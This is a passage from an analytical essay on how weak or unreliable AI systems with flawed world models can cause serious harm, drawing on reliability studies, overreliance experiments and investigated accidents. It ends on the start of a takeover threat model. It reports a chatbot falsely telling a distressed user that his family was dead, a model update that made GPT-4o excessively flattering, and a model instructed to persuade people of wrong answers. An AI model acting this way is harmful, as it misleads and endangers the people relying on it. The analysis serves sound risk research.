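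The two findings are compatible. Larger models seem to give more orderly answers within a fixed set of choices, but that order may not hold when the choices change slightly. Graham and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Zhou and Ackerman in which models' stated preferences didn't predict their behaviour on real tasks. More orderly answers to a questionnaire are therefore limited reassurance about a system that acts.

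### Whether agents have become more reliable

An agent's average success rate doesn't show how reliable it is. Suppose two agents each complete 60 percent of their tasks. One always succeeds at the same 60 percent and always fails at the rest, while the other has a 60 percent chance of success on each attempt at any task. If an operator picks a task at random and repeats it five times, the first agent has a 60 percent chance of succeeding every time, while the second has a chance of 0.6^5, or about 8 percent.

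*The Hot Mess of AI* provides some evidence about agents from SWE-bench, where each model made 30 attempts to repair each of 500 software faults, with up to 250 messages and an hour per attempt. Attempts with more actions than the median for that task scored about as well as shorter ones, but variance made up a much larger share of their error, which an operator who looked only at the average score would have missed.

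Other studies that Hägele and colleagues cite show similar gaps between accuracy and consistency. Bui and colleagues (2025) found that models with identical accuracy can disagree on 70 percent of individual predictions when only the random seed differs. Romanou and colleagues (2026) found that changing a prompt without changing its meaning can reduce a model's accuracy by up to 12 percent.

None of this evidence establishes whether agents' reliability has improved as fast as their accuracy. The SWE-bench analysis compares long attempts with short ones. To measure change over time, researchers would have to run successive generations of agents on the same tasks. They would also have to report how often the agents fail at tasks they can usually do, because error-incoherence on the software tests can rise simply because an agent gets better.

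### Systems far below the frontier

The evidence is most limited for the weakest systems. Apart from the tiny networks, the weakest models in the scaling experiments were small general-purpose language models, such as a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters. For models of that type, the reanalysis by Graham and colleagues supports the view that weaker models contradict themselves more, at least on exam questions. But size isn't the only factor, since one finetuned model they tested often contradicted itself without losing any of its ability at school mathematics.

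The experiments also provide little evidence about the effects of bad training data. Hägele and colleagues assumed that their tests contained no wrong labels, and believed that their models' learned objectives were close to what the tests measured. They add that if a training objective differs from what its designers intended, the resulting bias could dominate as a model's other errors disappear. A false rule that runs through a hospital's training data would create this kind of bias. A more capable model might learn the rule better, and its greater coherence would then make it repeat the error more reliably.

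Many of the simplest systems are fully consistent from run to run. A scheduling program with fixed rules gives the same output every time for the same case, so its error-incoherence is 0 even if it performs badly. If its list of drug interactions is outdated, it will miss the same interaction in every patient who takes those drugs.

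## The argument that serious harm needs little capability

A scheduling program with an outdated list of drug interactions has almost no abilities, but it can still injure patients because hospital staff act on its output. This is the basic reply to the inability argument. It has four premises:

1. A system's output can set off consequential acts without anyone judging it further.
2. Some of its outputs will be badly wrong.
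3. People won't catch all of the wrong outputs in time.
4. People do put weak systems in positions like this.

If all four premises are true of the same weak system, that system can cause serious harm. But each premise could be true of some system or other without anyone being harmed. A hospital, for example, might let only its most reliable software act unchecked and have nurses carefully check everything else. Most objections to the argument claim, in effect, that people treat AI systems roughly as this hospital does.

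Versions of the argument are fairly common. Gary Marcus, in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, worries about "mediocre AI" that is unreliable but widely deployed, and thinks that power, which often means access, matters more than intelligence. Bundy (2017), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, argues that the danger comes from machines that are too dumb, because people who see a program excel in one narrow area expect it to work outside that area too.

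### A valve, a virus and an adviser

Suppose a device picks a random number from 1 to 1,000 every minute and, whenever it picks 1, opens a valve that releases a dangerous amount of chlorine into a town's water. The device has no world model and isn't good at anything, but the chance that it opens the valve at least once in a day is 1 − 0.999^1440, or about 76 percent. Its ability to cause harm comes entirely from being connected to the valve and the chlorine tank.

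The random device fails the fourth premise, since no waterworks would install it. But a waterworks might install a cheap controller that sets the valve correctly 999 times in 1,000, and the one wrong setting could be just as dangerous as the random device's. People likewise deploy a weak AI system because it is useful most of the time.

The waterworks could also make the second premise false by fitting a valve too narrow to release a poisonous dose. No controller could then produce a badly wrong output, however bad its model. This safeguard works well where no useful output is dangerous. It works less well for drug doses, because a normal adult dose can kill a child.

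A virus also has no picture of the world. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to about a million new cases in the twentieth round of infection. But a virus can get into cells and copy itself, which is a capability. Almost all random strings of genetic material would do nothing, and the few that spread were selected from a vast number of variants. The example shows that harm doesn't need intelligence, but it doesn't show that harm needs no capability.

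A similar dispute followed a post by a LessWrong user, DialecticEel (2022), in *Misalignment Harms Can Be Caused by Low Intelligence Systems*. The post argues that simple statistical methods can do severe harm if they optimise for the wrong thing. One example is the A/B test, in which a company shows different versions of something to different users and keeps the one that gets, say, more clicks. DialecticEel approximates a company's total effect on a person as

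effect ≈ average interaction bandwidth × time,

where the bandwidth is roughly how strongly the company affects the person at any moment. A simple algorithm can score highly on both. Suppose somebody wrote a message that made every reader give all their money to one company. A very simple program could maximise the company's profits by showing it to everyone, and the prospect of a wide audience gives people a reason to try to write such messages.

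The commenter Dagon replied that finding or creating the message would almost certainly take a complex model, possibly a new one for each reader. On this view, attributing the harm to a simple program is misleading because it ignores the search for the message the program shows. DialecticEel answered that the last step can be simple and still determine the outcome. For example, making a drug is much harder than deciding which drug to give, but patients' health depends on that decision. Another commenter, "the gears to ascension", agreed that existing recommendation systems do harm but thought that one much smarter than its viewers would be far worse.

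Dagon's objection holds for harms that depend on something rare and carefully made, such as an irresistible message. It has little force against harms such as a wrong dose, which can happen without anyone searching for it. DialecticEel's argument concerns wrong objectives rather than distorted world models; an A/B test, for example, can measure clicks perfectly and still do harm. Its point that a system's effect depends heavily on its reach still applies to systems with such models.

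The third case is a weak AI adviser that people trust. It doesn't control a valve, and a person has to read its advice and decide what to do. The first premise therefore seems false in this case, unless people follow the advice without really judging it.

### How well people check automated advice

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with psychology students. In their third experiment, students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then reconsidered five of them with advice from GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that the researchers had told which answer to argue for. The model was right about the first four questions for some students and wrong about all four for others. It then argued for a wrong answer to the fifth, which students had already answered correctly with an average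 confidence of 95 percent.

Some students learned the right answer after each question and others didn't. Some talked with the model, while others saw only a one-line hint giving the model's answer. The table shows how often students switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

| Form of advice | Earlier advice | With feedback | Without feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | Right | 67% | 38% |
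| Conversation | Wrong | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Right | 25% | 19% |
| One-line hint | Wrong | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the model's influence. The gap between 38 and 48 percent could easily be chance. With feedback, students became much more careful, but in an earlier experiment, 61 percent still followed the model on a final question they were unsure about, after seeing that it had been wrong four times.

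These results qualify the objection that people notice and correct errors. People correct for a bad adviser if they quickly find out the advice was wrong. But as Jones and colleagues point out, people mostly ask for advice about things they don't know, and feedback on medical or financial advice may come late or never. A doctor who gives a slightly wrong dose may see the patient recover slowly and have no reason to blame the dose.

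GPT-4.5 isn't a weak system in general, and it was trying to persuade the students. Their own knowledge also gave them some protection. On the first question of the first two experiments, where they were very confident in their own answers, the model persuaded them 84 percent of the time when it was right and 57 percent when it was wrong. A less capable model might persuade them less often.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) comes closer to testing a weak adviser. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the model almost always got these wrong. People could always decline to answer. In one of the five experiments, they answered "I don't know" 17 percent of the time without AI and 1 percent of the time when they could consult it. The share of correct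 answers fell from 28 to 10 percent, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9.

Financial incentives helped a little. When a right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one cost 10 cents, people with access to the AI asked for advice less often and got 17 percent right, still only about half the score of people without it. These were film trivia questions with small stakes, so the result may not apply to settings like hospitals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three experiments with 1,372 people in which Shaw and Nave found a similar combination of lower accuracy and higher confidence, which they call "cognitive surrender".

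Wrong AI suggestions can mislead professionals too. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

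Expertise gave better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study of brain scans with only nine readers. False alarms from an AI system cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers considered unremarkable from 63.3 to 23.3 percent, but did not change that share among very experienced readers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people tend to defer more when an output is harder to verify, and that showing the system's reasons doesn't consistently help.

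The laboratory results may overstate how much people defer to AI in practice. In a randomised trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found that a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who didn't, so the doctors apparently weren't copying its assessments. But the comparison doesn't separate the cases where the chatbot was wrong from the rest.

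### Errors that nobody has time to catch

Even attentive operators need time to notice a problem, and errors accumulate until they do. Suppose a system makes 10 decisions a second, 2 percent of them are wrong, and its operators notice after an hour. They will then have to review 36,000 decisions to find 720 errors, and they may be unable to undo some of them.

Some tasks are automated so that a system can act before a person could. Bundy gives the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1983 American proposal to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. The system would have had to fire within seconds of detecting a launch, leaving no time for human approval. Existing early-warning systems had already mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack, and people had prevented any retaliation.

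### Why people would give a weak system power

One objection to the fourth premise is that people withhold power from systems that visibly fail. Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that even a superhuman AI system's power depends largely on what people allow it to do, and that people have good reason not to use systems they can't trust. If this distrust limits the power of very capable systems, it should limit the power of incapable ones even more.

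People don't always stop trusting a machine after seeing it fail, though. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which a robot led 42 volunteers to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles, and for others it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down. Smoke then filled the hallway and an alarm went off. All the volunteers followed the robot to an unfamiliar back exit instead of leaving through the marked door they had come in by.

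The researchers suggest that people under time pressure saw the robot as an authority figure. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Participants in the emergency also began to doubt the robot when it made obvious errors during the evacuation, although some still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. So the objection holds better when people have time to decide, as a manager choosing software does, than when they are in an emergency.

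The manager may have a different reason to accept a bad system. Suppose a program saves an agency $2 per decision compared with a clerk, but one decision in 1,000 does someone $5,000 of harm, an average of $5 per decision. If the agency pays for only a fifth of that harm, it loses $1 per decision and saves $2, so it has a financial reason to keep the program even if it knows the error rate. Society as a whole, including the agency, is $3 worse off per decision.

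*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence that organisations do accept bad systems. It examines 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a product sold as AI or otherwise data-driven caused harm by failing. It also mentions tenant-screening tools that gave landlords cheap, fast and not necessarily accurate reports, and a facial recognition trial by New York's transport authority that went ahead despite a reported error rate of 100 percent. Because the cases were selected for failure, they can't show how common such decisions are, but the argument only requires that they happen sometimes.

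Removing the systems that fail visibly also leaves in service the ones whose failures are hard to see, which best fit the third premise.

Another objection is that the fault lies with whoever connected the system. This is often right about blame, since nobody would blame the random device for poisoning a town. But the argument's conclusion is only that a weak system in such a position can cause serious harm, which can be true whoever is to blame. The objection is more useful as advice about prevention, since changing who connects what may be easier than fixing every weak system. It also assumes that whoever connected the system knew what they were connecting. Raji and colleagues count overstated and misrepresented capabilities among the main kinds of failure, so buyers may have had good reason to believe the product worked.

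### Harm that meets resistance

The inability argument is much stronger when someone is trying to prevent the harm. Grace notes that in competitive tasks, the value of a level of performance depends on whether it beats the opponent's.

Suppose a crude program tries to break into a company's network at random, and each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of working. If nobody responded, about ten of 10,000 attempts would succeed. If the company blocks the program after 20 failures, its chance of getting in is about 2 percent. To do better, it would have to disguise itself or choose its attempts well, and both take skill.

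Suppose a dosing program gives a dangerous dose one time in 1,000, and the pharmacy's checks miss these errors. Over 10,000 doses, it will endanger about ten patients. It can do this without becoming more capable, because nobody is adapting to stop it.

Once people realise that a system is hurting patients, they will try to stop it, and a weak system can't prevent them from switching it off. Its total harm is therefore roughly the harm it does per day multiplied by the number of days until somebody notices and acts. Scenarios in which AI takes control from people usually assume very capable systems because people resist from the start.

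The virus is a partial exception. It defeats immune systems without any intelligence, but only because it evolved the means to do so through natural selection. A weak AI system could also get past opponents if a skilled attacker supplied the abilities it lacked, though much of the relevant capability would then be the attacker's.

### Adding up the harm

The argument so far only shows that weak systems *can* cause serious harm. How much they cause, compared with strong ones, depends on how people use them. A rough estimate is

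expected harm = decisions × error rate × share uncaught × severity,

where severity is the average harm done by an uncaught error. Let one unit be a family losing a month's income. The figures in the table are invented.

| System | Decisions | Error rate | Share uncaught | Severity | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 10,000,000 | 2% | 5% | 1 | 10,000 |
| Strong | 100,000 | 0.2% | 50% | 50 | 5,000 |
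| Weak, with better checks | 10,000,000 | 2% | 2% | 1 | 4,000 |
| Strong, used three times as much | 300,000 | 0.2% | 50% | 50 | 15,000 |
| Strong, in the weak system's job | 10,000,000 | 0.2% | 50% | 1 | 10,000 |

In the first two rows, the weak system does twice as much harm as the strong one, but only because it makes 100 times as many decisions. Each of the strong system's decisions is 50 times as harmful on average, because people give it more important work and check it less. The third and fourth rows show that catching 98 percent of the weak system's errors instead of 95 percent is enough to reverse the order, as is tripling the use of the strong system.

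The last row, perhaps the most useful in practice, replaces the weak system with one that makes a tenth as many errors. If people trust the new system so much that they miss half of its errors instead of one in 20, the harm stays the same. The studies of overreliance suggest this could happen, although they don't show how much less people would check.

Multiplying the averages also assumes that people are equally likely to miss mild and severe errors. Suppose 198,000 of the weak system's 200,000 errors are harmless and the other 2,000 have a severity of 100, so the average is still 1. If checkers catch all the severe errors, the harm is zero. If all 2,000 are among the 10,000 errors that get through, the harm is 200,000. A program that sometimes prints a dose of 5,000 tablets is therefore safer than its error rate suggests, because people are likely to notice the mistake, while one that sometimes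 prints 4 tablets instead of 2 may be more dangerous.

### Whether the world model does any work

None of the four premises involves a world model, so the conclusion applies to any unreliable component placed in control. A worn valve or an ordinary software bug can also produce badly wrong outputs, and Bundy accepts that AI systems are not unique in this. He thinks AI differs because people have unrealistic expectations of it.

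A bad world model can still change how much harm an unreliable system does. Suppose two machines each double 1 percent of the doses they dispense. One does it at random, so a patient who takes 100 doses will receive about one double dose. The other has learned a false rule about one kind of patient, who makes up 1 percent of the total, and doubles every dose those patients receive. If the drug is dangerous only when taken in excess for weeks, the random machine will injure almost nobody, while the other could injure one patient in every 100.

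The false rule may also be harder to notice, because a patient who has always been given two tablets has no earlier dose to compare them with, while one who usually gets one may ask about the change. A language model with a false picture of the world can also argue for its answer, which a worn valve cannot do. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, conversations won students over 42 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for hints alone.

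## Cases of harm involving limited systems

Several investigated accidents involved automated systems that were weak at their task or good only at a narrow version of it. Four questions help to show what each case says about bad world models:

1. What did the system represent about the world?
2. How was that representation wrong or incoherent?
3. Did the error cause the harm?
4. Was bad data the source of the error?

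Accidents usually happen because several things go wrong, so an error can be necessary for the harm without being its main cause. On the fourth question, none of the official findings below attributes a death, injury or loss to disordered training data, although one identifies a wrong label in a map.

### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing as a self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but that the software never identified her as a pedestrian.

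The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier tracked positions and the usual goal of its class. For a vehicle, that goal was normally to continue along its lane. The software assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class and treated them as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
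| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

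Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the tracking history and treated Herzberg as a new object. It could not calculate a speed from a single position, so it repeatedly represented her as standing still while she was walking across the road. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software wrongly predicted that she would travel along the lane like a car.

This world model was incoherent because it classified the same object as a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at the next. It was also distorted because Uber's designers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among pedestrians' possible goals. The distortion alone might not have mattered. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's observed movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

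The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second so that it could rule out a false alarm or the human operator could take over. Uber also limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and did not let the software brake fully just to reduce the impact if braking at that limit couldn't prevent a crash.

The SUV was travelling at about 19.3 metres per second and had roughly 22 metres left, so stopping in time required

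19.3² / (2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 metres per second squared.

Tests at the site suggested that the SUV could decelerate at about 9 meters per second squared. If we ignore the time brakes take to build up force, immediate braking at Uber's limit would have reduced the impact speed from 39 miles per hour to about 17.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo's simpler system might have saved the pedestrian. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, it prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour before impact in the other three.

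These findings complicate Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, written before the investigation finished, in which a better world model alone would not have prevented the death. According to Fortune (2019), Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own estimate, but it is plausible because the revised software keeps an object's history when its classification changes and allows for people crossing away from crosswalks.

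The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and respond. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Five months earlier, the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely checked the video of operators at work. The errors in the world model were probably necessary for the death but not sufficient.

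Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators reported occasionally meeting pedestrians away from crosswalks, so there is little reason to blame a lack of data about people crossing the road. The designers hadn't provided for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The NTSB said that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system, which leaves open whether better training data would have made the classifications more stable.

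### The 2023 Cruise accident in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then moved forward again and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise (2024) released a technical analysis of the accident that it had commissioned from Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Exponent had access to the car's data and to Cruise's employees, but the public version has many redactions, and Exponent said it lacked time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. Koopman's later academic analysis (2024) is based on the same investigation, so it isn't independent evidence of what the software did.

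The car's model of the street was accurate at first. It had detected the woman 38 seconds before hitting her, and it correctly tracked her as a pedestrian until shortly after the Nissan struck her. It predicted her path and the Nissan's to check whether either would cross its own, but it did not account for a possible collision between the two.

After the Nissan hit her, the software classified her only intermittently. It last identified her correctly about 0.3 seconds before the second collision, and just afterwards began to brake and steer because it had detected something in the space ahead.

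A better world model might not have prevented this second collision. To avoid it, the car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, roughly when the woman landed in its lane. People typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect. Braking earlier could still have made the collision less severe, though Exponent didn't calculate by how much.

The error that led to the dragging came after the impact. The software estimated where the car had been hit using tracking data from just before the collision. At that moment, the laser sensors supplying the data detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact, even though it had braked for an object in front of the car.

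The software would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person. For the supposed side collision, it selected a less drastic response, which was to stop in the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic.

The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify its position as a suitable place to stop. The car set off again and reached 7.7 miles per hour. The woman's legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never tracked them.

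While the woman was under the car, one rear wheel turned at a different rate from the others. The software again misread the situation, treating this as a fault in the vehicle, and ordered an immediate stop.

Exponent concluded that the root cause of the dragging was the car's misclassification of the impact as a side collision, and that the map error contributed. The car would probably have stayed where it was if it had been right about either one. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact of some kind and would not have driven on without investigating. By that standard, the car was weak at responding to a collision, although it did no worse than a typical driver at avoiding the first impact.

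It is harder to say how much of the woman's injury came from the dragging, because she had already been hit by two cars, one of which had run over her. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said only that the car's continued movement had increased her risk of further injury and might have caused some.

The map label is the clearest example of bad data in these cases. But the software looked up the label instead of learning from it, so the case provides little evidence about how disordered data affects training. It does show that one wrong entry can matter a great deal when a second error makes the system rely on it.

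### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air defence system that uses radar to track flying objects and software to classify them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft that they had misclassified as missiles. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*). The second was a US Navy F/A-18C, whose pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, also died (The Register, 2004).

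The British inquiry found that the first battery had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. According to a ministerial statement in Hansard (2004), contributing factors included very broad criteria for classifying a target as one. The aircraft's identification system, which should have identified it as friendly by answering a coded radio signal, had also failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the inquiry suspected a power failure, and that the equipment had seemed to the crew to be working normally.

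The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, judged that Patriot had succeeded against eight of the nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and probably against the ninth. Its operating procedures were largely automatic and suited a heavy missile attack, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. But in Iraq, allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for each of the nine missiles.

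The ratio of friendly flights to missiles greatly affects how likely a missile warning is to be correct. Suppose the software mistakes one in 10,000 friendly flights for a missile and recognises every real missile. With 41,000 flights and nine missiles, it produces about four false warnings and nine true ones, so nearly a third of its warnings are false. With 1,000 missiles and the same number of flights, fewer than one warning in 200 is false. Operators who learned to trust the software in the second situation would be badly prepared for the false warnings in the first.

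The misclassifications contributed to the harm, but operators could have prevented it by doubting the warnings, as a Soviet officer did with a false missile alarm in 1983. The batteries also had poor links to other units that might have corrected the errors. The Defense Science Board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. The known problem with the classification was overly broad rules, and no investigator blamed training data.

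### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delays in treating it can be fatal. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, developed a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their records. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. The model scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who didn't 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Epic had reported figures of 76 to 83 percent.

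At the alert threshold that Wong and colleagues used, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. It also raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospital stays, and only 12 percent of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case, which gives them a reason to ignore the alerts.

The study did not show that these errors harmed anyone. Doctors can recognise sepsis without an alert, and a missed case does harm only if it delays treatment the patient would otherwise have received. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics promptly, so it may have helped some people. To measure the net effect, researchers would have to compare patients' outcomes with and without the model.

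Bad data may have been part of the problem. Epic had defined sepsis partly through billing codes, which don't reliably record who had the condition or when it began. Billing practices apply the same rules to many patients, so they can produce consistent errors, which training doesn't filter out well. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score could simply reflect that a doctor already suspected an infection.

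A later University of Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), tested how much this mattered. The model ranked patients correctly 87 percent of the time when the researchers included scores from a patient's whole stay. That fell to 62 percent when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 percent when they used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, which is when a warning would have been most useful.

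In 2022, STAT News reported that Epic had revised the model's definition of sepsis and its inputs, and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 results therefore don't measure the current version's performance.

### A death after conversations with a chatbot

In 2023, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had died by suicide after talking for about six weeks with a chatbot on the app Chai. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model that was small and weak compared with the leading models of the time. His widow, who shared records of the conversations with the newspaper, said she believed he would still be alive if he had not talked to the chatbot.

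The reports establish that the conversations happened and that the chatbot responded badly to a person in distress. According to press accounts of the transcripts, it also falsely told him that his wife and children were dead. A single false statement isn't enough to tell whether the model had a stable but wrong picture of his life or no consistent picture at all.

Whether the chatbot caused his death is much less certain, though it may have contributed. He had already become severely anxious about climate change, and suicide rarely has a single cause. The public account comes mainly from his widow and journalists, not from an official investigation that could weigh the conversations against everything else in his life.

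There is no evidence that false training data was responsible. One of Chai's founders told Vice that the company, not the developers of GPT-J, had optimised the chatbot to be more emotional, fun and engaging. If that contributed to its responses, what the company rewarded was more at fault than errors in the data. The company added a feature meant to direct users at risk towards help.

### Knight Capital as a control case

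The 2012 losses at Knight Capital, an American stock trading firm, are a useful comparison because the software involved was not trained on data. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in a 2013 order.

Knight was installing new trading code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, customer orders that reached the eighth server switched Power Peg back on.

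Power Peg broke each customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when a count of the shares traded showed that the full order was complete. In 2005, Knight had moved the counting to a different part of the program without retesting Power Peg. As a result, Power Peg kept sending orders after the customer's order had been filled.

Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades involving 397 million shares, and Knight lost over $460 million. Before trading began, its computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly.

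Even this program had a world model, though a very small one, since it was supposed to track how much of each order remained. Without that count, it treated completed orders as unfinished. The case is strong evidence that a system needs little capability to cause serious harm. But because programmers caused the error and no training data was involved, it is not evidence that learning from bad data creates a special danger.

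### What incident records leave out

Incident databases can't show how often disordered data leads to harm. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that reporting to these databases is voluntary and that they don't systematically record what investigators need to identify causes. Training data is only one of the possible causes they list, along with the training method, the developer's instructions to the system, and the code connecting it to its tools.

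Even a developer with full access may struggle to find the cause of an incident, and someone who has only a news report has far less information. Ezell and colleagues describe a 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suggested that several changes, each of which had seemed beneficial, might have combined to cause the problem.

The entries also group very different systems together. The AI Incident Database files The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) under two AI incidents, one for each shootdown, although the known classification problem was overly broad rules. It attributes the first to the US Air Force, but the battery belonged to the US Army. Someone would have to investigate each entry, not just count them, to learn how capable the systems were. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that made a user's computer unusable, but such a case is little evidence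 about weak systems if the agent ran on a frontier model.

Early reports can omit the most important facts. By the morning after the San Francisco accident, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. The company showed journalists a video that ended just before its car hit her, and did not tell them about the dragging. A database entry based on those first reports would have described a collision caused by a human driver, with no sign of a serious software error.

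The best-known cases are also unusually dramatic. Suppose that in one year weak models used in hospitals contribute to 500 deaths and self-driving cars cause five. If reporters learn of all five road deaths but only one in 250 of the hospital deaths, a database built from their reports will contain five road cases and two hospital cases. Incident records rarely include how often people used a system without harm, so researchers can't calculate an accident rate from them.

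These gaps probably hide some harm from disordered training data. After a car hits someone, investigators have a detailed log and a reason to examine it, but when a hospital model's errors harm a patient, staff may attribute the harm to illness. Still, gaps in the records aren't evidence of hidden cases. The investigated accidents support Claims 2 and 3 much better than Claim 1, which still rests mainly on experiments.

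The table gives the answers to the four questions for each case.

| Case | What the system represented | What was wrong | Did the error cause the harm? | Was bad data the source? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uber, 2018 | Objects on the road and their paths | Changing classifications, discarded history, no allowance for jaywalking | Probably necessary, along with an inattentive operator and limits on braking | Not established; investigators blamed design and safety culture |
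| Cruise, 2023 | The location of an impact and the edge of a lane | Frontal impact read as a side impact; lane edge mislabelled | Yes for the dragging; probably not for the first impact | Partly: a wrong map label, not training data |
| Patriot, 2003 | Whether a flying object was a missile | Allied aircraft classified as missiles | Yes, along with failed identification and too much trust in the software | No sign of it; the classification rules were too broad |
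| Epic sepsis model, 2021 study | A patient's risk of sepsis | Missed most cases and raised many false alarms | No harm shown | Possibly: unreliable labels from billing codes |
| Chai chatbot, 2023 | Unclear | False statements to a user in distress | Contested | No evidence of it |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | How much of an order remained | No count of completed trades | Yes | No: a programming and installation error |

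## Whether such harm could become catastrophic

The two Patriot shootdowns killed three people, more than any other accident described above. A catastrophe that killed millions would be about a million times deadlier. A weak system is unlikely to cause one by repeating ordinary mistakes, because people would probably notice and stop it first.

Much of the writing on this subject defines catastrophe even more strictly. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, uses the word for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or a permanent dictatorship. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even harm to a whole civilisation doesn't meet this definition if enough people and institutions survive to recover. So an argument can fail to show that weak AI could end humanity and still show that it could kill millions.

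### Why a weak system probably couldn't take over

The best-known route to catastrophe is a takeover, in which AI systems seize power from people and keep it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) focuses on systems that meet three conditions:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring great power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
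- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** those models represent reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

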